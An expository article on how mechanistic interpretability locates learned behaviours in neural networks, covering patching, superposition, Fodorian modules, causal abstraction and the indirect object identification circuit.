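# Whether learned behaviours in neural networks sit in separate modules or in distributed programs

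## Locating a behaviour in a neural network

A neural network acquires its behaviour from training data, and nobody decides beforehand which part of it will do what. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to work this out afterwards by examining and altering the inside of a trained network. Suppose a language model reliably adds two numbers, refuses a certain kind of request, or recites a poem. The behaviour may come from a part that an engineer could remove without harming anything else, or from a procedure whose steps run through parts that also do other work. Or it may be a fixed response to a trigger, with no mechanism of its own. Anyone who wants to delete a behaviour, or check that it is gone, needs to know which of these it is.

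### Weights, activations and the parts of a transformer

Training sets a network's weights, which then stay the same for every input. The network uses them to compute activations, which vary with the input. An artificial neuron computes its activation by taking a weighted sum of its inputs and applying a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 has an activation of 2 when its inputs are 3 and 4. When its inputs are 1 and 4, the sum is −2, so the activation is 0.

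Nearly all well-known language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each one, the residual stream, up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the stream twice. Its attention heads add something first, and then its MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer ℓ like this, leaving out a rescaling step:

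$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here *h* is the residual stream. Because every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the initial encoding of the tokens plus everything that earlier attention heads and MLP blocks have added. A researcher can therefore remove or replace one contribution and then run the rest of the computation.

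Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes three short lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens it can access, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to the stream. An MLP block works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, usually into a much larger space, applies the nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original size. The middle entries are what is usually meant by a transformer's neurons.

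### Ablation, patching and steering

The oldest kind of experiment is ablation, which removes a part's contribution to see what the network can no longer do. In a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLP blocks, two types of attention head work together to continue the sequence A B C A B with C. Heads of the first type, in the first layer, pass information about each token to the next position, so the position of C carries a trace of B. Heads of the second type, called induction heads, are in the second layer. At the last B, an induction head finds the position that carries this trace, and the network predicts C. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which ablating such heads damaged the model's ability to use its context, which is direct evidence that the heads contribute to that ability.

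An ablation must replace the missing contribution with some value, and zero is the simplest. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the part's average activation slightly better, because zero does not inherently represent absence in a network's activations. But any ablation is imprecise. For example, a model should complete the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations carry the facts that the text is English, that it makes a claim about a place, and that the place is the Colosseum. Removing a part that carries any of these facts may spoil the answer.

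Activation patching replaces an activation from one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one activation, say the output of the MLP block in layer 5, with the saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries some information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this for every layer gives a map of where the model carries such information. Both prompts are in English and ask about a location, so the map omits parts that only register the language or the kind of question. Patching between the English Colosseum prompt and an Italian version would instead pick out the parts that register language. A patching result concerns only the difference between two prompts and supports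 no conclusion about prompts of another kind.

Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. To push a model towards formal prose, one could average the activations at some layer over formal texts, average them over casual texts, and subtract:

$$v = \text{mean}(\text{formal}) - \text{mean}(\text{casual}), \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength of the added vector, and a negative α reverses its direction. If the prose changes as expected, the direction *v* has a causal influence on style, but the model may normally determine style in another way. Barez and colleagues warn that an added vector can disturb several features at once or work through a pathway that ordinary processing does not use.

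### Necessity, sufficiency and dissociation

A part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it can bring about the behaviour when the rest of the network lacks the relevant information. Patching can test for either, depending on which run receives the activations. The clean run uses a prompt that produces the behaviour, and the corrupted run uses an altered version of that prompt. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run ("noising") tests whether the clean activation is necessary. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

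Corrupting a component and restoring it can give different pictures of its role, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two imaginary circuits. Suppose the output needs both A and B. Corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run doesn't bring it back, because B is still wrong. If either A or B is enough, corrupting A alone has no effect, because B still produces the behaviour, while restoring A alone brings it back. An experimenter who only ablates components one at a time will therefore miss both A and B in the second circuit. Real transformers have this redundancy. Some "backup" heads become active once an experimenter has disabled the head that normally does the job. The replacement is partial, about 70 per cent in one measurement by McGrath and colleagues that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, so the disabled head still looks relevant, but less than it is.

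Tests of sufficiency can also overstate a component's role. A late component receives what earlier ones have computed, so restoring it may restore the whole behaviour, even though it could not have produced any of that behaviour alone. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit (a set of components and the connections between them) typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour, and that it is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls for four results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples.

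Showing that a part of a network is separate also requires testing the behaviours it is not supposed to affect. Suppose that ablating part A ruins a model's arithmetic but spares its translation. A may be specific to arithmetic, or arithmetic may just be more fragile, so that any damage of that size would impair it first. A double dissociation addresses the second possibility by showing that damage to A impairs arithmetic but not translation, while damage to another part, B, does the reverse.

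Suppose arithmetic and translation both drew on one common resource *r*, with scores *f(r)* and *g(r)* that never fall as *r* rises. If arithmetic is worse after damage to A than after damage to B, then damage to A left less of the resource, so translation should be no better after damage to A than after damage to B. In a double dissociation it is better, so a single common resource cannot explain the data, however fragile either ability may be. A single dissociation does not rule out that explanation.

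### The older dispute

Neurologists debated whether brain functions were localised or distributed long before artificial neural networks existed. In 1861 Paul Broca, a surgeon in Paris, described a patient who understood much of what people said to him but could say little more than the syllable "tan". The autopsy revealed damage to the left frontal lobe. In 1874 Carl Wernicke reported on patients with damage further back, in the left temporal lobe, who spoke fluently but understood poorly. Together with Broca's case, these come close to a double dissociation between producing speech and understanding it. Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, searched the cortex of rats for the memory of a maze and could not find a specific location for it. In experiments he published in 1929, errors rose with the amount of cortex he removed, and the site of the cut made little difference. His result has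 the same weakness as every ablation in a redundant system, because a rat can find its way by sight, smell or touch, and if a cut removes one of these, it can still use the others.

In the 1980s the connectionists, who modelled the mind with networks of simple units, gave the distributed view a mechanism. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 1986 how a concept can be a pattern across many units, and Hinton showed in the same year that networks learn such patterns from training. The rival idea, that each concept has its own neuron, is called the grandmother cell. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, trace that name to a joke and point out that the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to pictures of her co-star Lisa Kudrow. Connectionist models also complicated the use of double dissociations as evidence for modules. In 1995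 David Plaut reported on a reading network in which damage at one place impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones and damage at another place did the reverse, although the network had no separate component for either kind of word. A double dissociation therefore rules out a single common resource but does not prove that there are two modules. It also falls well short of showing the features by which the philosopher Jerry Fodor identified a module.

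### Superposition: a direction instead of a neuron

Even if no single neuron carries a concept, the concept may still have its own direction in the space of activations. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input such as "is written in French". Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate superposition with three colours and two neurons.

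| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On paper, these are three arrows of equal length from the centre of a clock face, pointing to 3, 11 and 7 o'clock. To recover a colour, one projects the activations onto its arrow (multiplying the coordinates in pairs, then adding) and sets negative results to zero. When only green is present, the projections are 1 for green and −0.5 for each of the others, so the readout is exactly green. When red and green are both fully on, the readout is 0.5 for each of them and 0 for the third colour, which gives the right colours at half strength.

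If neuron 2 is ablated, green and blue become indistinguishable because both leave −0.5 on neuron 1, while red is unharmed. Neuron 1 responds to all three colours, so someone who tested this network neuron by neuron would report that it has no place for green. Removing whatever lies along green's arrow instead makes green disappear, while red and blue, each presented alone, still read 0.75. Green therefore has a fairly clean location, but finding it requires testing arrows rather than individual neurons.

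The method depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are present at once. A dark red (one third red, nothing else) and a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue) both land on the point (1/3, 0). Such collisions cannot happen if at most two of red, green and blue are present. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove for their model that, with *d* neurons and the arrows spread as evenly as possible, this type of readout identifies the active features as long as there are fewer than roughly the square root of *d* of them.

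Networks can learn these arrangements during training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in opposing pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, as a pentagon. The researchers thought it very unclear how far this applies to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

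Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, as superposition predicts. This is a common argument for superposition, but it fails because a rotation alone has the same effect, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two features each align with one of two neurons, turning both features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, even though there are no more features than dimensions. Whether the cause is superposition or rotation, neurons may be the wrong units for locating a behaviour. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect the individual axes to be the right units, because no operation there treats them as special.

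### Three meanings of "localised"

Researchers who say that a fact or skill is localised may mean any of three things, and much of their disagreement comes from confusing these meanings.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Representational localisation | A readout from a few units recovers the information, on examples that played no part in fitting the readout |
| Causal localisation | An intervention on a few units changes the behaviour as predicted |
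| Editable localisation | A change to a restricted set of weights changes the behaviour, also when the question has other wording, and leaves unrelated behaviour alone |

In the Colosseum example, a researcher would test the representational claim by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input, to recover the city from a handful of neurons. Success shows that those neurons contain the information, but it may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, or other neurons may contain it just as well. A powerful enough probe can succeed even on noise, so careful experimenters also train it on random labels and measure how much worse it does.

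Showing that a component causes a behaviour requires an intervention, but a successful intervention on activations does not show which weights to change. Swapping an activation changes the answer to one input, whereas changing the weights that produced it may also change the answers to many others, because the network uses the same weights for every input. The best-studied mismatch between locating a behaviour and editing it concerns causal tracing, a patching method that researchers have used to choose where to edit facts.

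A successful edit also doesn't show where the knowledge was stored. An engineer could alter the last layers so that any mention of the Colosseum leads to "Paris". This might work even if the model had retrieved "Rome" much earlier, because the edit would override the stored fact without changing it.

A claim of any of the three kinds has to name its units. In the colour example, green occupies one direction but both neurons, so whether it is localised depends on which units are chosen. Freedom in choosing units also makes it easier to find structure that is not there. Directions are often found with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which some autoencoders' directions barely moved from their random starting points, yet these autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones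 on several standard tests.

A claim that a behaviour is localised must also specify how many units are allowed, because any behaviour is localised if every unit can be included. Counts of different kinds of unit are not comparable, because ten attention heads are ten pieces of the architecture, while ten directions in the residual stream may involve every coordinate of it. The informative result is how the effect grows as units are added, compared with the effect of the same number of randomly chosen units.

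## What counts as a module, a program or an encapsulated response routine

The units responsible for a behaviour may form a module, part of a longer procedure or the trigger for a stock reply, and finding them does not show which. Philosophers, psychologists and biologists developed criteria for distinguishing these in people and animals, mostly before large neural networks existed. Some of these criteria apply to networks better than others.

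### Fodor's modules

The usual starting point is Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), which challenged the popular view that a person's beliefs shape what they see. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) argued that perception involves inference but, like a reflex, ignores most beliefs. Someone who sees a friend's finger jab towards their eye will blink, however sure they are that the friend means no harm. Similarly, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal even to a person who has just measured them. Many psychologists had concluded that beliefs shape perception because light reaching the eye carries too little information to fix what a person sees, so the mind must infer the rest. Fodor replied that this confuses two properties of a reflex, which involves no inference and also ignores what the animal believes or wants. He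 thought perception lacks the first property but largely shares the second.

Fodor called this insensitivity informational encapsulation, and described a module as a "special-purpose computer with a proprietary database". A module can use its input and its own store of information, but not all the information in the rest of the mind. Its own store may be large. A system that parses English sentences, for example, needs a whole grammar, but it is still encapsulated if it cannot use what the listener knows about the speaker.

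Fodor identified modules by nine marks, of which encapsulation is the most important. In his account, a module need only have most of them to an appreciable degree. The middle column below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), and the right-hand column adapts it to networks.

| Mark | In a mind | In a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | It handles a narrow range of inputs | Testable: vary the inputs and record which ones engage the part |
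| Mandatory operation | The right stimulus starts it, whatever the person wants | Testable: instruct the model not to respond |
| Limited central accessibility | Its intermediate results do not reach consciousness | Partly: check whether other processes, or the model's own account, use them |
| Fast processing | It takes half a second or less | Hardly: a standard transformer puts every token through every layer |
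| Informational encapsulation | It cannot use information stored elsewhere | Testable: supply relevant information and look for a change |
| Shallow outputs | They are cheap to compute and not very specific | Hardly: there is no agreed measure of depth |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own circuitry | Testable: see whether the same units serve it on every input |
| Characteristic breakdown | Damage can impair it alone | Testable: ablate the part and measure other abilities |
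| Characteristic development | It appears on a set schedule, without much learning | Partly: copies saved during training show the schedule, but the behaviour is learned |

Fixed architecture can mean strong or weak localisation. A strongly localised system occupies a limited amount of circuitry that does nothing else. Brain imaging generally supports only weak localisation, in which systems occupy overlapping networks. For example, the fusiform face area, a brain region that researchers once thought was reserved for faces, also responds to cars and birds. Tracing a behaviour to a few attention heads does not establish strong localisation unless ablations show that the heads do nothing else.

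The dispute over whether human perception is encapsulated has shown that a test can go wrong in several ways, one of which is leaving the boundary of the system vague. In the McGurk effect, people who hear "ba" while watching lips form "ga" report hearing "da". The lip movements count as outside information if the system is hearing alone, but not if it is a single speech perception system that takes in both sounds and lip movements. Anyone who tests a network for encapsulation must likewise define beforehand what is inside the process and what is outside it.

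The test can also pick up an effect that arises after the process being tested. In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one. In a follow-up, the experimenters told participants to report only how far away the target looked, and the difference disappeared, which suggests that effort had changed judgement, not vision. A language model's final answer may similarly change because later layers overrode a process that stayed the same, so the output of that process is worth measuring as well as the text.

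Experience can shape a process that a person's current knowledge doesn't affect. Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion varies between cultures, apparently because of what people see as children, but adults still see the illusion after measuring the lines. Further training can change almost any process in a neural network, so encapsulation is only interesting if it concerns information the network has while its weights stay the same.

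Not everyone accepts that modules must be encapsulated. Peter Carruthers, who argues that the whole mind is modular, requires only that a module cannot use all of the information outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that systems that meet this condition may count as unencapsulated in Fodor's sense. Nearly all parts of a transformer would meet it, because layer 3, for example, can never use what layer 10 is about to compute. *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), by Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban, makes functional specialisation the main criterion instead. This is close to what most interpretability researchers want to know, which is whether a part does one job and whether they can remove it without damaging anything else. A part may meet that standard and still take in information from everywhere, so researchers need to test for encapsulation separately.

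### Fixed action patterns, motor programs and affect programs

In 1938 Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described how a greylag goose retrieves an egg from outside her nest. She stretches out her neck, puts her bill over the egg and draws it towards her. If an experimenter removes the egg halfway through, she finishes the movement anyway. Lorenz and Tinbergen were among the founders of ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, and ethologists call such a movement a fixed action pattern. The University of Basel's *The Foundations of Cognition* defines it as a highly stereotyped sequence, typical of a species, that runs to completion once a key stimulus starts it. Some ethologists also required that external stimuli not control its form, a criterion that Simply Psychology's *Fixed Action Pattern* traces to Robert Hinde.

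The goose's egg-rolling only partly meets Hinde's criterion. The pull towards the nest is fixed, but touch guides the small sideways movements that keep the egg from rolling away, and these stop when the egg is gone. The response also doesn't start automatically. Intropsych's *Konrad Lorenz* describes the goose doing a double take before she reaches for the egg.

George Barlow thought "fixed" was the wrong word. He wrote in *How Animals Communicate* (1977) that animal behaviour is seldom so stereotyped, and he recommended "modal action pattern", a name he had proposed in 1968, for behaviour that clusters around a typical form. Identical wording is likewise a poor criterion for a routine in a language model. A model that always picks its most probable next token will repeat any answer word for word when given the same prompt, while one that picks tokens partly at random will vary even a stock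 phrase. It is more useful to compare the variation in the suspected routine with the variation in the model's other replies, across differently worded prompts.

Psychologists developed a related idea by studying skilled movement. Karl Lashley argued in 1951 that a pianist's fingers move too quickly for the feeling of each keystroke to trigger the next, so the player must have prepared some of the sequence in advance. In 1968 Steven Keele defined a motor program as a set of muscle commands that the brain organises before a movement begins, so that the whole sequence can run without feedback from the body. Dewey (2007) finds many characteristics of motor programs in the goose's egg retrieval.

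This idea is harder to apply to language models than the others, because a language model always gets feedback. Each word it produces becomes input for the next, so a reply that looks like a prepared sequence could be a chain in which each word triggers its successor. If a researcher replaces a word in the middle of the reply, a chain should go off course, while a prepared sequence should recover, just as the goose continues her movement without the egg. Better evidence would come from changing the activations just before the reply begins. If this alters a much later word, even when the experimenter holds the words in between constant, then the network had prepared that word in advance.

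The third version comes from research on emotion, where Paul Ekman used the term "affect program" for a stored mechanism that, once triggered, coordinates facial expression, tone of voice and changes in heart rate and breathing. The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued in 1997 that such programs account for short episodes of fear, anger, disgust, surprise, joy and sadness, but not for emotions like guilt or envy, which depend on a wider range of thoughts. Affect programs resemble Fodor's modules in that they can run despite what a person knows. For example, someone may flinch from a snake behind glass while knowing that it cannot reach them. But Ekman also described "display rules", the social conventions by which people mask an expression that has already started. Other information can therefore affect the triggering of a response and its final expression to different degrees. The stereotyped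 refusals of language models are an obvious candidate for this kind of routine, and information might likewise change the wording of a refusal without preventing it from starting.

### Programs and causal abstraction

Unlike a response routine, a program must have intermediate steps that mean something on their own. If a network adds numbers by running a program, it should compute intermediate values such as a partial sum, and changing one of these should change the answer accordingly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make this idea precise in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They describe both the algorithm and the network as sets of variables, some of which determine others, and look for a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables.

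One of their examples is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the pairs are alike in being "same" or "different". With inputs *x₁* to *x₄*, each 0 or 1, an algorithm for it needs three further variables:

- *B₁* is 1 if *x₁* and *x₂* are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- *B₂* is 1 if *x₃* and *x₄* are equal, and 0 otherwise.
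- *C*, the answer, is 1 if *B₁* and *B₂* are equal, and 0 otherwise.

Here is a small network that does the task, adapted from theirs. It has four neurons in its first layer:

$$p_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad p_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad q_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad q_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)$$

Write *p* for *p₁* + *p₂* and *q* for *q₁* + *q₂*. Each is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it does not. The remaining layers compute

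$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p-q|-0.99\,(p+q)\big)$$

which is 0 when *p* and *q* are equal and 0.01 when they differ. The proposed map reads *B₁* as 1 when *p₁* and *p₂* are equal, *B₂* as 1 when *q₁* and *q₂* are equal, and *C* as 1 when *y* is 0.

To test the map, run the network on (1, 1, 0, 1). The first pair matches and the second does not, so *p* = 0, *q* = 1, *y* = 0.01 and the answer is 0. Now run it on (0, 1, 0, 0), save *p₁* and *p₂*, and put them into the first run. The algorithm predicts that with *B₁* switched to 0, and *B₂* still 0, the answer should become 1. In the network *p* and *q* are now both 1, so *y* is 0, which the map reads as 1. There are only four combinations of *p* and *q*, and the network agrees with the algorithm on all of them. The general condition is

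$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big)=\mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

where 𝓛 is the network, 𝓗 is the algorithm, *i* is an intervention on the network, ω gives the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

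The choice of units matters here too, because *B₁* belongs to the pair of neurons. If the experimenter had moved only *p₁*, which is 0 in both runs, nothing would have changed and the prediction would have failed.

Outputs alone could not have identified the algorithm. With inputs of 0 and 1, a rival algorithm that compares *x₁* with *x₃* and *x₂* with *x₄* gives the same answers, because both algorithms in effect check whether the number of ones is even. But the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both leave all four neurons at zero, although *x₁* equals *x₃* in the first and not in the second. No map can recover from that layer whether *x₁* equals *x₃*, so the network doesn't use the rival algorithm.

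Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In earlier work that Geiger and colleagues describe, researchers trained a network on the same kind of task and found no sets of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables. After they rotated the space of a layer's activations, the variables appeared. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation from examples, adjusting it until swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

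A network may also follow an algorithm at one level of detail and not at a finer one. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. One version takes remainders directly, and the other obtains them by repeated subtraction. Starting from 17 and 5, both reach the remainder 2, but only the subtraction version passes through 12 and 7. Anything that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, but not the reverse. A researcher who finds the 2 inside a network therefore can't yet claim that the network also computes 12 and 7. Likewise, researchers have reported a trigonometric algorithm in small networks trained on modular addition, and each intermediate value in that description needs its own evidence.

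### The triviality objection

Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping between physical states and computational ones, then nearly any object implements nearly any computation. Causal abstraction has a similar problem if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, even though it also requires interventions to match, which was supposed to prevent this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with such mappings, and under the paper's assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, provided that the swapped values are ones that real inputs could produce.

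They assume that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, that suitable activations at any layer can produce any output, that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and that the network solves the task. The rival algorithm failed in the four-neuron example because the first layer gives (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) the same activations, which breaks the condition about keeping information. By contrast, Sutter, Minder and colleagues show that, with exact arithmetic, a transformer language model with random initial weights almost certainly keeps its inputs distinct at every layer.

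Roughly speaking, if activations still identify the input, a sufficiently elaborate map can itself compute the algorithm's variables from them. After a swap, the map can return whatever activations make the network produce the required answer, so the network gets credit for computation that the map does.

This happens in practice as well as in proofs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps and tested them on held-out examples. On the task with two pairs, a small network with random, untrained weights reached over 80 per cent interchange intervention accuracy. On a language task where the model must work out who receives something in a sentence about two people, language models with random weights reached 100 per cent. The method also found alignments in trained models too small to do the language task. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn that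 task at around training step 3,000, but a powerful map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to that only in the fully trained model.

That last contrast is the best argument for keeping maps simple, but it doesn't establish how simple they should be. There is evidence that some networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss it. A more flexible map might find that information, or might make the network appear to store information it doesn't. The experiments were also limited, because a map can exist in theory without anyone being able to learn it. One algorithm, which copies the first input to an intermediate variable, stayed at around 50 per cent even with the non-linear maps the researchers used.

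Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the definition. In their view, implementation is easy to achieve, but people want more than that from an explanation. If researchers cared only about one fixed list of inputs, a strange map that gave complete control over the network would be hard to fault. But they normally want to predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child has solved the two-pair task with shapes and smiling or frowning faces. If the child works by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, they should also manage shapes and arrows, provided they can tell up from down. If they can't, the explanation was wrong, or at least too general.

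Geiger and colleagues offer a way to test whether a map supports such predictions, but no rule for choosing maps. They would prefer maps that use the network's own encoding, and they think the right restriction may differ between brains and networks and between tasks. A map must do more than succeed on held-out examples of the same kind to pass the test, since the maps for random networks had succeeded on those. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict whether a model would cope with variants of a task, such as deciding whether a price lies in a range when the price is in Turkish lira.

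### Linear maps can fail too

Restricting the map to linear functions blocks the general proof, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a linear map can still find a variable that the network does not use. In their thought experiment, a language model chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. Adding it cannot change the model's behaviour, yet a swap can make gender appear to control the verb.

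An example with invented numbers shows how. Let *s* be the coordinate that controls the verb, with "is" below zero and "are" above, and let *g* be the useless gender coordinate. The prompt about a man has (*s*, *g*) = (−1, −2), and the prompt about a woman has (−1, 2), so both are singular. We replace the man's value along the diagonal, the direction halfway between the two axes, with the woman's. The woman's activations minus the man's are (0, 4), which projects onto the diagonal as (2, 2). Adding this to the man's activations gives (1, 0), so *s* is above zero and the model continues with "are". Swapping the other way lowers *s* and leaves the woman's verb singular. Every swap agrees with the absurd algorithm "men take singular verbs, women take plural ones", because swapping along the diagonal turns a difference in *g* into a change in *s*.

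Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. They found one for a nonsensical algorithm in Pythia-1B, a real language model with no added neuron, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Their other example is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. A published benchmark had suggested that models add two-digit numbers using a variable for carrying the one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the slightly more flexible map found a two-dimensional subspace in which swaps changed the tens digit as the carrying algorithm predicts. But removing that subspace only reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at about 99.1. This is strong evidence against the carry variable but not proof, because networks can compensate for lost parts, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge. They also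 showed that the direction separating prompts with a carry from those without could steer answers by amounts other than ten, which no carrying procedure would do.

The method should also be tested on cases where it ought to fail. If the same kind of map "finds" the algorithm in a random network, or finds a ridiculous algorithm in the trained one, a high score for the favoured algorithm means very little.

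### Location and encapsulation are independent

Where a process is and what information it can use are separate facts about it. The body provides all four combinations.

| | Ignores relevant information | Uses relevant information |
|---|---|---|
| Localised | The knee jerk uses a short pathway through the spinal cord, and expecting the tap does not prevent it | Moving a finger depends on a small group of spinal nerve cells, but almost any belief can decide whether it moves |
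| Distributed | The Müller-Lyer illusion arises in a visual system spread over many areas, and measuring the lines does not remove it | Choosing a chess move draws on widespread parts of the brain and on anything the player knows about the game or the opponent |

An engineer could make a language model answer a certain password with "Access denied" in four ways. A single neuron might detect the password and force the reply. If that neuron also received information about whether the user has permission, the reply would depend on context, but the same neuron would still control it. Alternatively, a thousand neurons with other functions might each make "Access denied" slightly more likely when the password appears. They too could either respond to the user's permission or ignore it.

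A tester who types the password a hundred times without mentioning permission would get "Access denied" every time from all four designs. The constant reply does not locate the mechanism, because one neuron and a thousand can produce the same words. It doesn't show encapsulation either, because the tester never supplied information that should have changed the reply. Printed text also hides variation in the model's probabilities, because a model that always picks the most likely token will print "Access" whether it gave that token a probability of 51 per cent or 99 per cent.

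If a model still refuses after being told that the user has permission, the refusal may not be encapsulated. The model may have failed to understand the message, or it may have taken the permission into account and still had a reason to refuse. The tester needs a case in which permission clearly calls for a different reply, and evidence that the model has the information, such as a correct answer when asked directly whether the user has permission.

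### Tests for the cases

Fodor and the ethologists did not propose tests for language models. The translation of their criteria into the following ones is this reference's own.

- For a module, disable the candidate part and, separately, random parts of the same size. Only the loss of the candidate should ruin the behaviour, and it should spare other abilities. Another part with the opposite effects makes the case stronger.
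- For a program, name the intermediate values and swap them one at a time. The outputs should change as the algorithm predicts, including on inputs unlike those used to find the values. The same method should fail on a random network and on an absurd algorithm, and removing the values should harm the behaviour.
- For encapsulation, give the network information that ought to change the result and confirm that it can use this information for another purpose. Then check both the output of the process and the final text.
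- For a response routine, find what triggers it, compare its variation with that of other replies, and disturb it midway to see whether it still runs to its end.
- If a reply is constant and none of these tests has succeeded, call it a fixed output and leave its mechanism open.

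## Indirect object identification: a circuit of attention heads

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this.

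A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a token with a higher logit is more probable. Wang and colleagues subtracted the other name's logit from the correct name's logit. This difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences that they generated from 15 templates. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model preferred the correct name in 99.3 per cent of the sentences.

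A simple algorithm could solve this task by finding the names in the sentence, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that a set of attention heads does roughly this.

### From "John" to "Mary"

They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's contribution for everything that comes later. Path patching replaces it only along a chosen route, such as the one straight from the head to the output, and so separates what a head adds to the answer from what it passes to other heads. The replacement activations came from the same sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. In the order in which the model computes them, the steps are:

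1. At "went", *previous-token heads* record that the preceding word was "John".
2. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John" and add a signal that this name has occurred before, and where. *Induction heads* add the same kind of signal by way of the record at "went".
3. At the final "to", four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) copy this signal from the second "John" into the residual stream, where it alters the queries of later heads.
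4. Also at "to", three *name mover heads* attend to earlier names and copy them to the output. The altered queries steer them away from "John", so on average 59 per cent of their attention goes to "Mary".
5. Two *negative name mover heads* attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they find. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging limits the cost of confident mistakes.

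Induction heads normally help continue a repeated sequence, so after the second "John" they would favour "went". In this circuit, their output instead points to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads pass on both the identity and the position of the repeated name, and the position has the larger effect.

The evidence that name mover heads copy names is especially direct. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. For name mover heads, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

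Eight backup heads, which matter mainly when other heads are damaged, bring the circuit to 26 heads in seven classes. The circuit uses 1.1 per cent of all pairs of head and token position. But it includes only attention heads. Removing any one MLP block after the first did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads depend on a good deal of computation that the circuit leaves out.

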